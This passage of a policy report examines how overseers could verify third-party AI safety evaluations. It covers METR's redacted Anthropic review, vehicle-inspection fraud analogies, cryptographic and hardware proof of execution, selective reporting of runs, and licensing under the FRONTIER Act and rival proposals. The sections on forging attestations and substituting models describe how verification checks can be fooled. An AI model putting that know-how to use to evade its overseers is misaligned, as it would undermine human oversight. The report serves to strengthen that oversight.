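On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked on it for eleven weeks, without payment, and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

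METR tested no unreleased models for this study. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR lists measurements of the training process, scores of internal models and forecasts among the material it saw. METR therefore depended on Anthropic's records, which the public has to judge from METR's account.

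That account has large gaps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

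The remaining evidence supports a much less definite conclusion. The main public estimate is that scores on a combined index of AI tests have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. A reader with only these figures couldn't rule out that progress had barely sped up.

A private record can show uncertainty that the public version leaves out. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up of its research at less than a factor of 2. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2 but said a higher figure was plausible. Unlike the two versions of the Evolv report, these don't contradict each other, but the public one sounds more certain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the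 risk of catastrophe from the models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Its decision to publish the second conclusion suggests that METR wasn't only trying to please Anthropic.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026) says that an earlier Anthropic report also relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public. METR did not review whether it was right to leave that evidence out.

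Anthropic makes a serious argument for secrecy in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's alternative is to give evaluators deep access and let them publish their evidence and conclusions. But Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

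Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She thinks this would let outside scientists judge which evaluators are competent and make it harder for companies to get away with choosing friendly ones. She admits that METR fell short of this when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, because it published its methods but not its prompts or code.

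Publishing more evidence would mainly help expose lax work and poor judgement. A fraudulent evaluator could invent evidence as easily as a conclusion, and Cotra accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not "outright lying".

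## Proof made while the test runs

An evaluator that invents a test can wait to write the records until it knows what result it needs. Proof of execution makes this much harder. It is evidence, created during the test, that a stated program ran on a stated model and gave a stated result. Vehicle inspection has simple versions of it, such as test equipment that reports straight to the state and cameras that show the car in the test bay.

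### Connected equipment and cameras in garages

According to Auto Express, Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) says "ghost" MOTs, which are certificates for cars that never came to the garage, account for about 80 percent of MOT fraud. The agency's first step was to stop testers typing in readings by hand. DVSA's *The rules for connected MOT equipment have changed* says that any roller brake tester bought new from 1 October 2019 had to connect to the official MOT system. DVSA's *MOT special notice 02-21* set a similar rule for emissions equipment at most centres applying to open from May 2021.

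Connected equipment stops a tester from typing in a false number, but the tester can still attach it to a different car, as Mexico City's technicians did. DVSA's *What connected MOT equipment means for you* mentions experiments with reading the car's computer during the test, which could link the results to that car.

The agency has also asked testers to photograph each car. It first planned to capture only the number plate, but DVSA's *How we're combating fraud and error within the MOT* says it now wants the whole vehicle shown in the test bay. In the first trial, described in DVSA's *Photos of Vehicles at MOT*, about 170 testers at 62 garages uploaded more than 13,000 photos in six weeks. One tester sent a clear photo of a car in a gravel car park instead of a test bay. At ten of the garages, first tests still took about 40 minutes, while retests rose from 7 minutes to 9.

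More than 300 garages had uploaded over 60,000 photos by the end of a second trial, and 92 percent of uploads had worked, according to DVSA's *National rollout of Photos at Test* (2026). The agency began a national rollout on 3 August 2026 by giving another 2,500 garages access.

These results show that garages can use the system, but the agency gave no figures on whether it reduces fraud. Taking a photo is still voluntary, so a tester who sells ghost MOTs can skip it.

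Faking a photo takes some effort. The tester takes the picture through the MOT service, which uploads it without saving it on the phone. Garage Talk's *Is this going to stop Ghosting?* reports a limit of five minutes between opening the link and taking the picture. But one tester who commented on the agency's posts said that dishonest garages swap number plates between similar cars, and suggested photographing the chassis number too. Several testers pointed out that a picture of a car on a ramp doesn't prove that anyone inspected it.

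Video can show more of the inspection. Ratchet+Wrench's *Mass. to Use Video Recordings to Guard Against Auto Inspection Fraud* (2017) reports that Massachusetts introduced it in October 2017 and expected to save at least $2.5 million a year, partly by sending out fewer undercover cars. Rhode Island DEM's *Annual EPA Report 2020* (2025) lists wide-angle cameras as a replacement for covert visual audits.

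In The Drive's *New Massachusetts Car Inspection System Is Tough But Honest*, a driver describes taking his car to his usual inspector after the Massachusetts cameras came on. The inspector measured the window tint for the first time and repeated the brake-light test so that the camera could record it, but didn't check the fog lights or look under the bonnet. This is only one inspection, but it suggests that a camera can make an inspector more careful about the steps it records.

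### An observer and a plan fixed in advance

The simplest AI counterpart to the camera is a human observer, whom an overseer could send to watch the evaluator start the test or ask to follow it on a shared screen. The observer could also bring 20 new tasks in a sealed file, so that the evaluator couldn't have prepared the results in advance. But if the evaluator reaches the model through an API, the observer can't tell whether the model named on the screen is the one answering. Long tests are also tedious to watch, and an observer who leaves after an hour can't vouch for the rest of the test.

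An observer can't tell whether the evaluator chose its tasks or scoring rules after seeing some results. A cryptographic hash function can help. It turns any file into a short string of characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file containing only the digit 1 into a string that starts with 6b86b273, and a file containing only the digit 2 into one that starts with d4735e3a.

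Suppose the evaluator's plan is to allow the model one attempt per task:

1. Before the test, it writes "1" in a file and sends the overseer the hash, 6b86b273 and so on.
2. It runs the test.
3. It hands over the file, and the overseer computes the hash again.

If the evaluator allowed two attempts and changed the file to match, the hashes would differ. In this tiny example, the overseer could guess the plan early by hashing 1, 2, 3 and so on. The evaluator prevents this by adding a long random string to the file and revealing the string only at the end. A real file would contain all the tasks, the scoring rules, the model version and the pass mark, and the evaluator can commit to them without showing the tasks to anyone who might leak them to the developer.

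A hash of a test plan doesn't prove that the test took place. An evaluator could also register hashes of three plans and reveal only the plan that gave the best result, so the overseer should insist on seeing every plan it has a hash for.

Fixing everything in advance can also make a test worse, because good elicitation depends on trying a prompt, seeing it fail and improving it. The evaluator should be free to experiment first and then commit to a plan for the final run. The evaluator should keep records of both stages, since the experiments may contain the best evidence of what the model can do.

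Some evaluation software lacks even this basic protection. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which proposes a common format for testing AI agents, acknowledges that its current reports are unsigned and that anyone who handles them could edit them. Its developers plan to add hashes, signatures and sealed answer keys.

### Time-stamped logs held by someone else

The evaluator can use hashes during the test as well. Each time a run ends, its software computes

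hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where H is the hash function, rᵢ is the new transcript, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and ‖ means that the two are joined together. It sends hᵢ to an independent organisation, which records the time. If the evaluator later altered transcript 200, then hash 200 and every later one would no longer match.

The hashes for 1,500 runs take up less than 100 kilobytes, so they cost little to store. The tasks stay secret because the organisation that holds the hashes never sees a transcript.

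The log proves that the transcripts existed by a certain time, but not that they are genuine. A forger could write 1,500 false transcripts in advance and submit their hashes at a believable pace. But the forger would have to finish them before seeing the developer's access log, and couldn't change them afterwards to match it.

The accounting argument for such logs is that records made at the time are harder to dispute. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but warns that without "contemporaneous records" and truly independent verification, oversight begins too late.

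### Recomputing a sample of the answers

An overseer can also check whether the named model produced the text in a transcript. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes this problem from the point of view of a customer, who may get answers from a smaller model than the one a company advertises. An evaluator that committed the AI version of clean piping would likewise name one model and give the overseer text from another.

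Giving the model the same prompt again and comparing the answers often fails as a check, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on what else they are processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and gave 80 different outputs.

Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by checking one token at a time. A model gives every possible next token a score, ℓᵢ. The software then adds a random number gᵢ to each score and picks the token with the highest total,

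zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where T is the temperature. The random numbers come from a "seed", so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them. The checker feeds the finished transcript into a trusted copy of the model, works out which token should have won at each position, and measures how far the reported token falls short.

Suppose "open" scores 5.0 and "run" scores 4.6, the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.9, and T is 1. The totals are 5.1 and 5.5, so the model should write "run". A rounding difference of 0.01 wouldn't change that. A different model might score "run" at only 3.9, giving it a total of 4.8, and would write "open" instead.

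With the right model, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The method could also detect a model that had been compressed to 4 bits per number to make it cheaper to run. Given 300 tokens from an honest server and 300 from one running the compressed model, it would rank the compressed one as more suspicious over 99.9 percent of the time. It was less reliable at detecting a small change in temperature when the checker used different hardware.

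Checking takes less computing time than running the test, because a computer can process a finished text several times faster than it can write one. But the checker needs the seed and a copy of the model. For an unreleased model, the overseer would probably have to work on the developer's premises. If the overseer asked the developer to do the check, it would be relying on a company that may itself have supplied the wrong version.

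Another approach is to save a compact "fingerprint" of the model's internal activity with each answer. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a fingerprint that needs less than a thousandth of the storage required to save that activity directly. But someone could write any text, run it through the model afterwards and save a matching fingerprint. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) therefore calls such fingerprints proof of reconstructability, not of authentic generation. Using a shared seed gives a forger much less freedom to choose the text.

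Other methods need only the text of the answers and a copy of the claimed model, which they use to judge what it would be likely to write. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write at any temperature. The paper tests this method on 143,955 responses from commercial services, including 26 honest ones. Substitution is hard to detect when a company swaps the model in only some of its answers. Other tests that allow for the same range of honest settings had no power to detect a 10 percent substitution from 200 requests.

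None of these methods checks what the model was responding to. In a hacking test, an evaluator could feed the model false error messages so that it gave up. Every token would still pass the checks, because the model's replies would be genuine.

### Secure hardware that signs the result

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. They can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program they loaded. The processor signs it with a secret key in the chip, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public records.

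Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to design an evaluation for a developer and an evaluator that don't trust each other:

1. A secure machine starts from software that anyone can inspect and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a hash of the software together with the key.
2. The developer and the evaluator check the signature. The developer sends its model and the evaluator sends its tasks and test program, encrypted so that only the sealed area can read them.
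3. The machine hashes the model, the tasks and the program, and runs the test.
4. The chip signs a statement linking those hashes to the score, and the machine posts it in a public log.
5. When the developer later offers the model to users on a secure machine, their software can check that it has the same hash as the tested one.

The scheme keeps the tasks secret from the developer and the model's weights secret from the evaluator. This secrecy may persuade developers to accept the scheme even if they care little about catching dishonest evaluators.

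The signed statement should also include a fresh random number from the overseer, so nobody can present an old result as a new one. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) reports a small trial in which the checking software rejected both a reused statement and a forged outcome. The trial used a placeholder label instead of a real model's hash.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. It was slow and expensive because the secure machine had no GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, against $0.12 on an ordinary GPU, and security accounted for only a factor of about two in that difference. At the prototype's speed of 1.84 tokens a second, 1,500 runs of 20,000 tokens each would take one machine about half a year.

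The prototype also had to use a version of the model compressed to 4 bits. This version answered 51.4 percent of the questions in a knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model on a GPU, though the two set-ups also differed in other ways. In a test for dangerous abilities, a similar loss could let a model pass when it would otherwise fail.

Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models, including one with 397 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), on up to eight secure GPUs. A model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5 percent slower on four GPUs and 3 percent slower on eight. Poorly configured software made some models 30 to 40 percent slower. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so they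 have an interest in reporting small slowdowns. They measured only speed and did not test the security. They also used a single machine, whereas the largest models may need several.

Few customers can use this protection yet. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the services of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that none offered this kind of attestation to customers running its models through an API. He expects the technology to be ready in two to three years and thinks the companies' product decisions are holding it back. Three of the four offered tools for evaluating models, but none of the tools signed the results.

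Everyone who relies on an attestation must trust the chip's manufacturer. A design flaw or a stolen key could let someone produce a valid attestation for a test that never ran. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on chips from different manufacturers, so that readers can choose which to trust. But this gives an attacker more chances to steal the model or the tasks, since breaking into any one of the machines would be enough.

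The overseer must also trust whoever houses the machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment to forge attestations on current server chips. Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside what their products protect against. An evaluator's office is therefore a poor place for the machine, and so is the developer's data centre if the overseer worries that the evaluator and developer may collude. A data centre run by a neutral company would be better, though the developer would have to send its model there.

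### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a particular model gives a particular answer to a particular question.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like the hash of a sealed plan. Software converts the model's calculations into a long list of equations that only a correct calculation can satisfy. The developer then runs the model on the question and produces the answer and a proof that all the equations hold. The overseer can check the proof in seconds or less, without seeing the weights.

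In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate this for whole evaluations. They combined proofs for many test questions into a certificate showing that a secret model had reached a stated accuracy or fairness score on public data.

Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) compares several systems, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) adds one designed mainly to prove how a model was trained.

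| System | Model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkCNN | Image classifier, 15 million parameters | 88 seconds |
| zkPyTorch | Llama 3, 8 billion | 150 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, covering only part of the work |

zkLLMPoT also needs about half an hour to commit to a model of that size. The figures are hard to compare, partly because proving a text one token at a time repeats work that a single pass over the finished text does only once.

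Proving all 1,500 runs of 20,000 tokens would take more than 140 years of computing at zkPyTorch's speed. At zkLLM's speed, the estimate is up to about 150 days, but the actual time would probably be longer because long transcripts take more time per token. An overseer could instead ask for proofs of only 30 randomly chosen runs, which would take about three days at zkLLM's speed. The evaluator would have to hand over hashes of all 1,500 transcripts before learning which ones the overseer had chosen.

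Adding computers may help less than hoped. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that proving stopped getting faster beyond 16 processor threads because the threads were waiting for data from memory. *NanoZK* (2026) describes proving a model layer by layer, but its attention calculation (the step that relates words to each other) needed more than 128 gigabytes of memory even at a width of 512, which is tiny by current standards.

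Weaker checks are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes checking only the neurons on a path through the network. Committing to the whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds and checking the path took 12 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama 2 7B. But the checker sees some of the model's weights, and a single check could miss cheating elsewhere in the network.

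The largest language model in these measurements has 13 billion parameters, about one-thirtieth as many as the largest model that Asad and Grunseid ran on secure hardware. Ansari estimates that these proofs will be practical for leading models in roughly five to ten years.

### What each method can establish

No single method can establish all four of the things an overseer needs to know about an evaluation.

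| Method | Test ran | Right system | Due effort | Truthful report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Yes, while watching | Only the name on the screen | Partly | Partly |
| Plan hashed in advance | No | No | No | Reveals changes to the plan |
| Log held by a third party | Shows when records existed | No | No | Reveals later changes to records |
| Recomputed sample | Yes, for the sampled answers | Yes, with a trusted copy | No | For the sampled answers |
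| Secure hardware | Yes | Yes, if the hash matches the released model | No | For each signed score |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Yes, if the commitment matches the released model | No | For each proved answer |

The column on effort is nearly empty because a computer can confirm that a program ran correctly, but not that it was a good program. A secure chip will sign a score obtained with a bare prompt, even if good tools would have doubled it. Readers may wrongly assume that a signed result is sound.

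Signed records can still help an overseer judge the evaluator's effort, because they show which prompts the evaluator really used, but a competent person has to read those prompts.

### Leaving out unfavourable runs

An evaluator can also mislead with genuine results. Suppose a model would solve 22 percent of the tasks in the long run, and passing requires a score below 20 percent. If chance decides each task independently, the model will pass a 500-task test about 13 percent of the time. An evaluator that ran the whole test five times and published only the lowest score would have about a 50 percent chance of reporting a pass. With ten runs, the chance would be about 75 percent. Secure hardware would sign each score correctly, and a zero-knowledge proof of each score would be valid.

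Ansari notes that trust in today's evaluation reports depends on their being "honest and complete". Signatures help with honesty, but completeness requires a register of all runs. Before each run, the evaluator would ask the overseer for a serial number, which the software would include in the signed result. If the overseer issued five numbers and received one result, it would ask about the other four. Some runs crash, so the evaluator should be able to explain a missing result, provided it has kept whatever the run produced.

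The public log in *Attestable Audits* could serve as a register, because the secure machine posts the result itself. But a register covers only the runs that go through it. The evaluator could do trial runs on an ordinary machine and start the official run once it knew which settings gave a low score. Comparing the register with the developer's access log would reveal these trial runs, unless the developer was helping. A developer could also test ten versions of its model in private and submit only the one that passed. That may be proper if it releases that version, which is why the hash of the released model matters so much.

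### Tests that need human judgement

Proof of execution works best when a program can run the whole test. But many safety tests need people, so they can't be written in advance as a program. Experts may grade a plan for an attack, or spend days looking for ways around a model's safeguards, changing their approach after each reply.

Part of the work can still leave proof. Secure hardware could sign the model's answers and each expert's marks, along with the times. If an expert opened a ten-page transcript and marked it 20 seconds later, the overseer would have good reason to doubt the mark. Two experts could each submit a hash of their marks before seeing the other's, so that neither could copy. If an AI grader runs on the secure hardware, the overseer can confirm which grader marked the answers, but not whether it marked them well.

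Filming the experts or recording their screens would resemble the cameras in Massachusetts and would probably make the experts follow the visible steps more carefully. But an expert can look at a transcript for 15 minutes and still miss the dangerous part through fatigue, lack of skill or indifference, and the recording would look much the same in each case.

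## Licences, assignment and penalties for evaluators

Good records and repeat tests can expose a false report, but they deter other evaluators only if the evaluator that wrote it is penalised. In Texas, a Dallas garage kept issuing certificates for more than a month while the state database held evidence of its clean scanning.

### When cheating does not pay

The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler set out the basic condition in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), which deals with officials who take bribes. Someone who cares only about money will stay honest if

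p × F > G

where G is the gain from cheating, p is the chance of being caught and punished, and F is the penalty. Suppose a lenient report would bring an evaluator $1 million in future contracts, and p is 20 percent. The penalty must then exceed $5 million ($1 million ÷ 0.2).

The chance of punishment is lower than the chance of detection. If an overseer detects 20 percent of false reports but loses half of those cases at a hearing, the chance of punishment, p, is 10 percent, and the penalty must exceed $10 million. Many evaluators are small non-profits that might go bankrupt before paying that much.

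Losing a licence can serve as the penalty instead. Suppose a licence would bring an evaluator $600,000 a year more than other work would for the next ten years. That adds up to $6 million, enough to deter the false report. But an owner who discounts future income by 10 percent a year would value the licence at only about $3.7 million, which isn't enough.

The threat of losing a licence disappears if evaluators compete on price until licensed work pays no better than other work. Becker and Stigler therefore suggested paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, or taking a deposit that they would forfeit for misconduct. A non-profit has no owners to lose money, but its staff may care about the work and their reputations more than a calculation of financial losses suggests.

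Large penalties are dangerous if the overseer makes mistakes. If it wrongly punishes honest evaluators with probability q, the condition becomes

(p − q) × F > G

With p at 20 percent and q at 5 percent, the penalty must exceed about $6.7 million. An honest evaluator would then expect to lose about $330,000 per assessment through bad luck. That is more than the low estimate for the cost of a basic AAL-1 audit, so honest firms might leave the field.

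### What the FRONTIER Act bill would do

The most detailed American plan for licensing evaluators is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Its sponsors drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). LegiScan's page on the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. They introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. It appears to have gone no further.

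An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. The bill lists findings that would oblige this official to revoke a licence:

- The IVO's written plan for its assessments is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models that it verified do not reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.
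- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has broken its other duties under the bill.

The duty to follow the plan could be useful against lax evaluation, but only if the plan makes specific promises, such as three attempts per task and two weeks of elicitation, because an IVO can hardly break a promise of "appropriate elicitation".

The finding about unsafe models penalises honest mistakes harshly. An IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame. A competent evaluator would have no defence if it missed a danger nobody knew how to detect. This gives IVOs a reason to be thorough, but also to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness in each report, which would make serious warnings harder to spot.

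A fraudulent report would violate the bill's ban on knowing, material misrepresentations and omissions. The IVO's lead assessor would have to sign each report and certify that it was accurate and omitted nothing material. This would make it hard for the assessor to blame a junior colleague for the wording, but an overseer would still have to prove what the assessor knew.

The bill would also give the overseer much of the evidence it needs. IVOs and developers would have to keep each report and its supporting material for at least five years, and give them to the Under Secretary or the attorney general on request. "Supporting material" might not include the transcripts of runs that the IVO discarded, which can be the most revealing records. The Under Secretary could settle this by regulation.

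The bill would let the Under Secretary order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" a result they doubted. It doesn't require a different IVO to carry out that assessment. An overseer would learn much less if the original IVO repeated its own assessment or if the developer chose the second IVO.

The bill sets no fine for an IVO. Its penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaches of the verification rules apply only to developers, so the main sanction for a dishonest IVO would be the loss of its licence. A general federal law makes lying to a government agency a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. That law would probably cover a fraudulent report, but it wouldn't cover a lax one.

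If a catastrophe followed an assessment, a licensed IVO would be liable only for death or serious physical injury, and only if the victims proved by "clear and convincing evidence" that its wilful misconduct caused the harm. A company that lost $2 billion in a catastrophic cyberattack could not recover the money from the IVO, even if the IVO had invented the whole assessment.

There is good reason to give evaluators some protection, since few would accept work that could make them liable for billions of dollars after an honest mistake. But this immunity also covers some losses caused by fraud. NTIA, an agency in the Commerce Department, has suggested that thriving outside evaluation may depend partly on exposure to liability, perhaps including liability for auditors.

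The bill does not provide for covert tests. The Under Secretary might be able to introduce them under a general power to make rules for overseeing IVOs, but the bill does not clearly require a developer to lend its model for a test and keep the test secret.

A separate part of the bill covers more developers and has weaker safeguards. Any developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. These auditors would need "demonstrated competence" but no licence. The developer could forbid them to copy or keep documents, and only the developer would have to keep the audit report. An overseer that later suspected a lax audit might find that the auditor had no records.

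### Anthropic's rival draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company has been circulating in Congress. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). They could take money from the developer as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act bill sets the same deadline.

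The main difference is that nobody would check the evaluators' competence. They could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them, as Hashim explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). Removing an evaluator from such a register would be a weak threat, because its staff could probably register again under a new name.

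Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Economists found this behaviour in emissions inspection, even though the garages were licensed. Developers would also choose their own IVOs under the FRONTIER Act bill, so licensing would only limit this competition.

An evaluator's warning would also carry less weight under Anthropic's draft than under the FRONTIER Act bill. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to make its own case in court to block a model, and the judge would not have to defer to the evaluator's findings. Under the bill, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model without going to court first.

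Anthropic's draft bill leaves each evaluator to decide whether it is qualified, although the company's earlier proposals, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, call for at least one "qualified" independent evaluator. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft turned those proposals into legal language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, but that change would still leave evaluators to judge their own qualifications.

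### Rules in Europe and the American states

The European Union has a form of licensing for evaluators of some AI products, though not for evaluators of general-purpose models. Its AI Act will require certain high-risk systems to pass an assessment by a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved. The notified body must be independent of the companies it assesses and carry liability insurance, and the authority can suspend or withdraw its approval. But the product's maker chooses and pays the notified body.

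Under the EU's code of practice, developers should give external evaluators free access to general-purpose models that could pose "systemic risks", according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The AI Act also lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate such a model on its behalf. This is probably the Commission's best protection against a lenient evaluator, because the developer has no say in the appointment.

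The UK appears to have no law that licenses AI evaluators. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the government planned a voluntary code of ethics as a step towards certifying individual professionals. Certifying people as well as firms makes sense, because vehicle inspectors who changed garages seemed to take most of their strictness or leniency with them.

Illinois's SB 315 requires third-party audits, unlike the comparable laws in California and New York, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In June 2026, two California legislators announced plans to coordinate their bills on standards for outside assessments, as MLex reported in *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

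Both federal proposals would override state laws that require frontier developers to undergo outside evaluation. A weak federal law could therefore leave evaluators with less supervision than some states would have chosen.

### The case for and against licensing

A licence gives an evaluator something to lose. It can also give the overseer a right to inspect records, and it helps clients who can't judge an evaluator's competence.

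One objection to licensing is that nobody yet knows what a good evaluation requires. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If a licence prescribed particular tests, evaluators might keep using them after better ones appeared. The FRONTIER Act bill partly avoids this problem by letting each IVO propose its own methods and requiring a plan for keeping them up to date.

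Licensing also gives politicians power over evaluators. The Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, would appoint the official who grants and revokes licences. That official would take advice from expert panels but wouldn't have to follow it. An administration could use this power against an evaluator that embarrassed a favoured company, or demand harsh findings about a company it disliked. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that recent Supreme Court decisions will further weaken the independence of federal agencies.

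A reasonable response is to keep licences but make revocation harder to abuse, with published reasons and a quick appeal to a court. The stronger objection to licensing is that New York and California licensed all of their garages, and many still passed dirty cars. Screening applicants seems to matter less than checking their work afterwards and being willing to revoke licences.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

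The overseer can also reduce the gain from cheating. In the example above, a lenient report was worth $1 million because it won the evaluator more contracts. If someone other than the developer decided who got the next contract, the evaluator might gain only the $100,000 it saved by doing less work on the current evaluation. At the same 20 percent chance of punishment, a penalty of just over $500,000 would be enough to deter cheating.

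The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. AI companies could opt in to a fee that paid for the system. The proposals differ mainly in who would choose the evaluator:

| Proposal | What evaluators need | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act bill: IVOs | Federal licence | Developer | Presumably the developer |
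| FRONTIER Act bill: compliance auditors | Demonstrated competence | Developer | Developer, regardless of the result |
| Anthropic's draft | Registration | Presumably the developer | Developer may pay, regardless of the result |
| Clearinghouse | Accreditation | Clearinghouse | AI companies, through a fee |

The best evidence for a clearinghouse is the reform in Gujarat, but that reform combined random assignment with backchecks, and factories had to take part. A voluntary clearinghouse would attract developers that already accept scrutiny, and the rest could stay out.

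The clearinghouse could also come under the same pressure as the evaluators. If companies could stop paying its fee at will, it would have a reason to avoid assigning them strict evaluators. Congress could prevent this by making the fee compulsory. Listed companies already pay a compulsory fee to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, although they still choose their own auditors.

Developers would sometimes have good reasons to refuse an assigned evaluator, for example if it had poor security or also advised a competitor. But an unrestricted veto would undermine assignment. If three evaluators were qualified and each developer could reject one, every developer could reject the strictest, which would soon have no work, and the other two would learn to be less strict. A developer should therefore have to give a reason, and the clearinghouse should decide whether to accept it.

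Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a fund for assessors, run by an independent non-profit, with a published definition of who qualifies. Such a fund could free evaluators from depending on a developer's fees, but it wouldn't by itself stop the developer from choosing a lenient evaluator or denying access to a strict one.

### Too few qualified evaluators

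All these plans depend on having enough evaluators to choose from, but the field is tiny, and an expert in biological risks can't simply take over a test of hacking skills. If only three evaluators could do a particular job, random assignment would give the developer its favourite a third of the time.

The proposed FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage of IVOs. An IVO could give part of an assessment to a specialist subcontractor while remaining responsible for the whole. The largest developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one that could take on a client, so if no applicant qualified, the requirement would never take effect. The rule that applicants must be independent of the AI industry could make this more likely, because many people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that make them.

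A shortage also makes the threat of revocation less believable. An overseer that closed one of three IVOs would lose a third of its evaluators and punish honest staff along with dishonest ones. Accounting lost one of its five large international firms when Arthur Andersen collapsed after its 2002 conviction for obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

An AI overseer therefore needs penalties between a warning and closure. It could fine the evaluator, suspend the assessor who signed the report, or make the evaluator pay for someone else to repeat the work. The FRONTIER Act bill allows for regulations on corrective action, but Congress would probably have to add the fines.

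The shortage of evaluators could ease. Evaluators have had little reason to train more people for work that developers can cancel. Guaranteed assignments at a fair price could attract more people, which is one of the aims of the Federation of American Scientists. Until the shortage eases, requiring a few thorough evaluations of the most dangerous models would be safer than licensing weak evaluators for many models.

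### Whistleblowers

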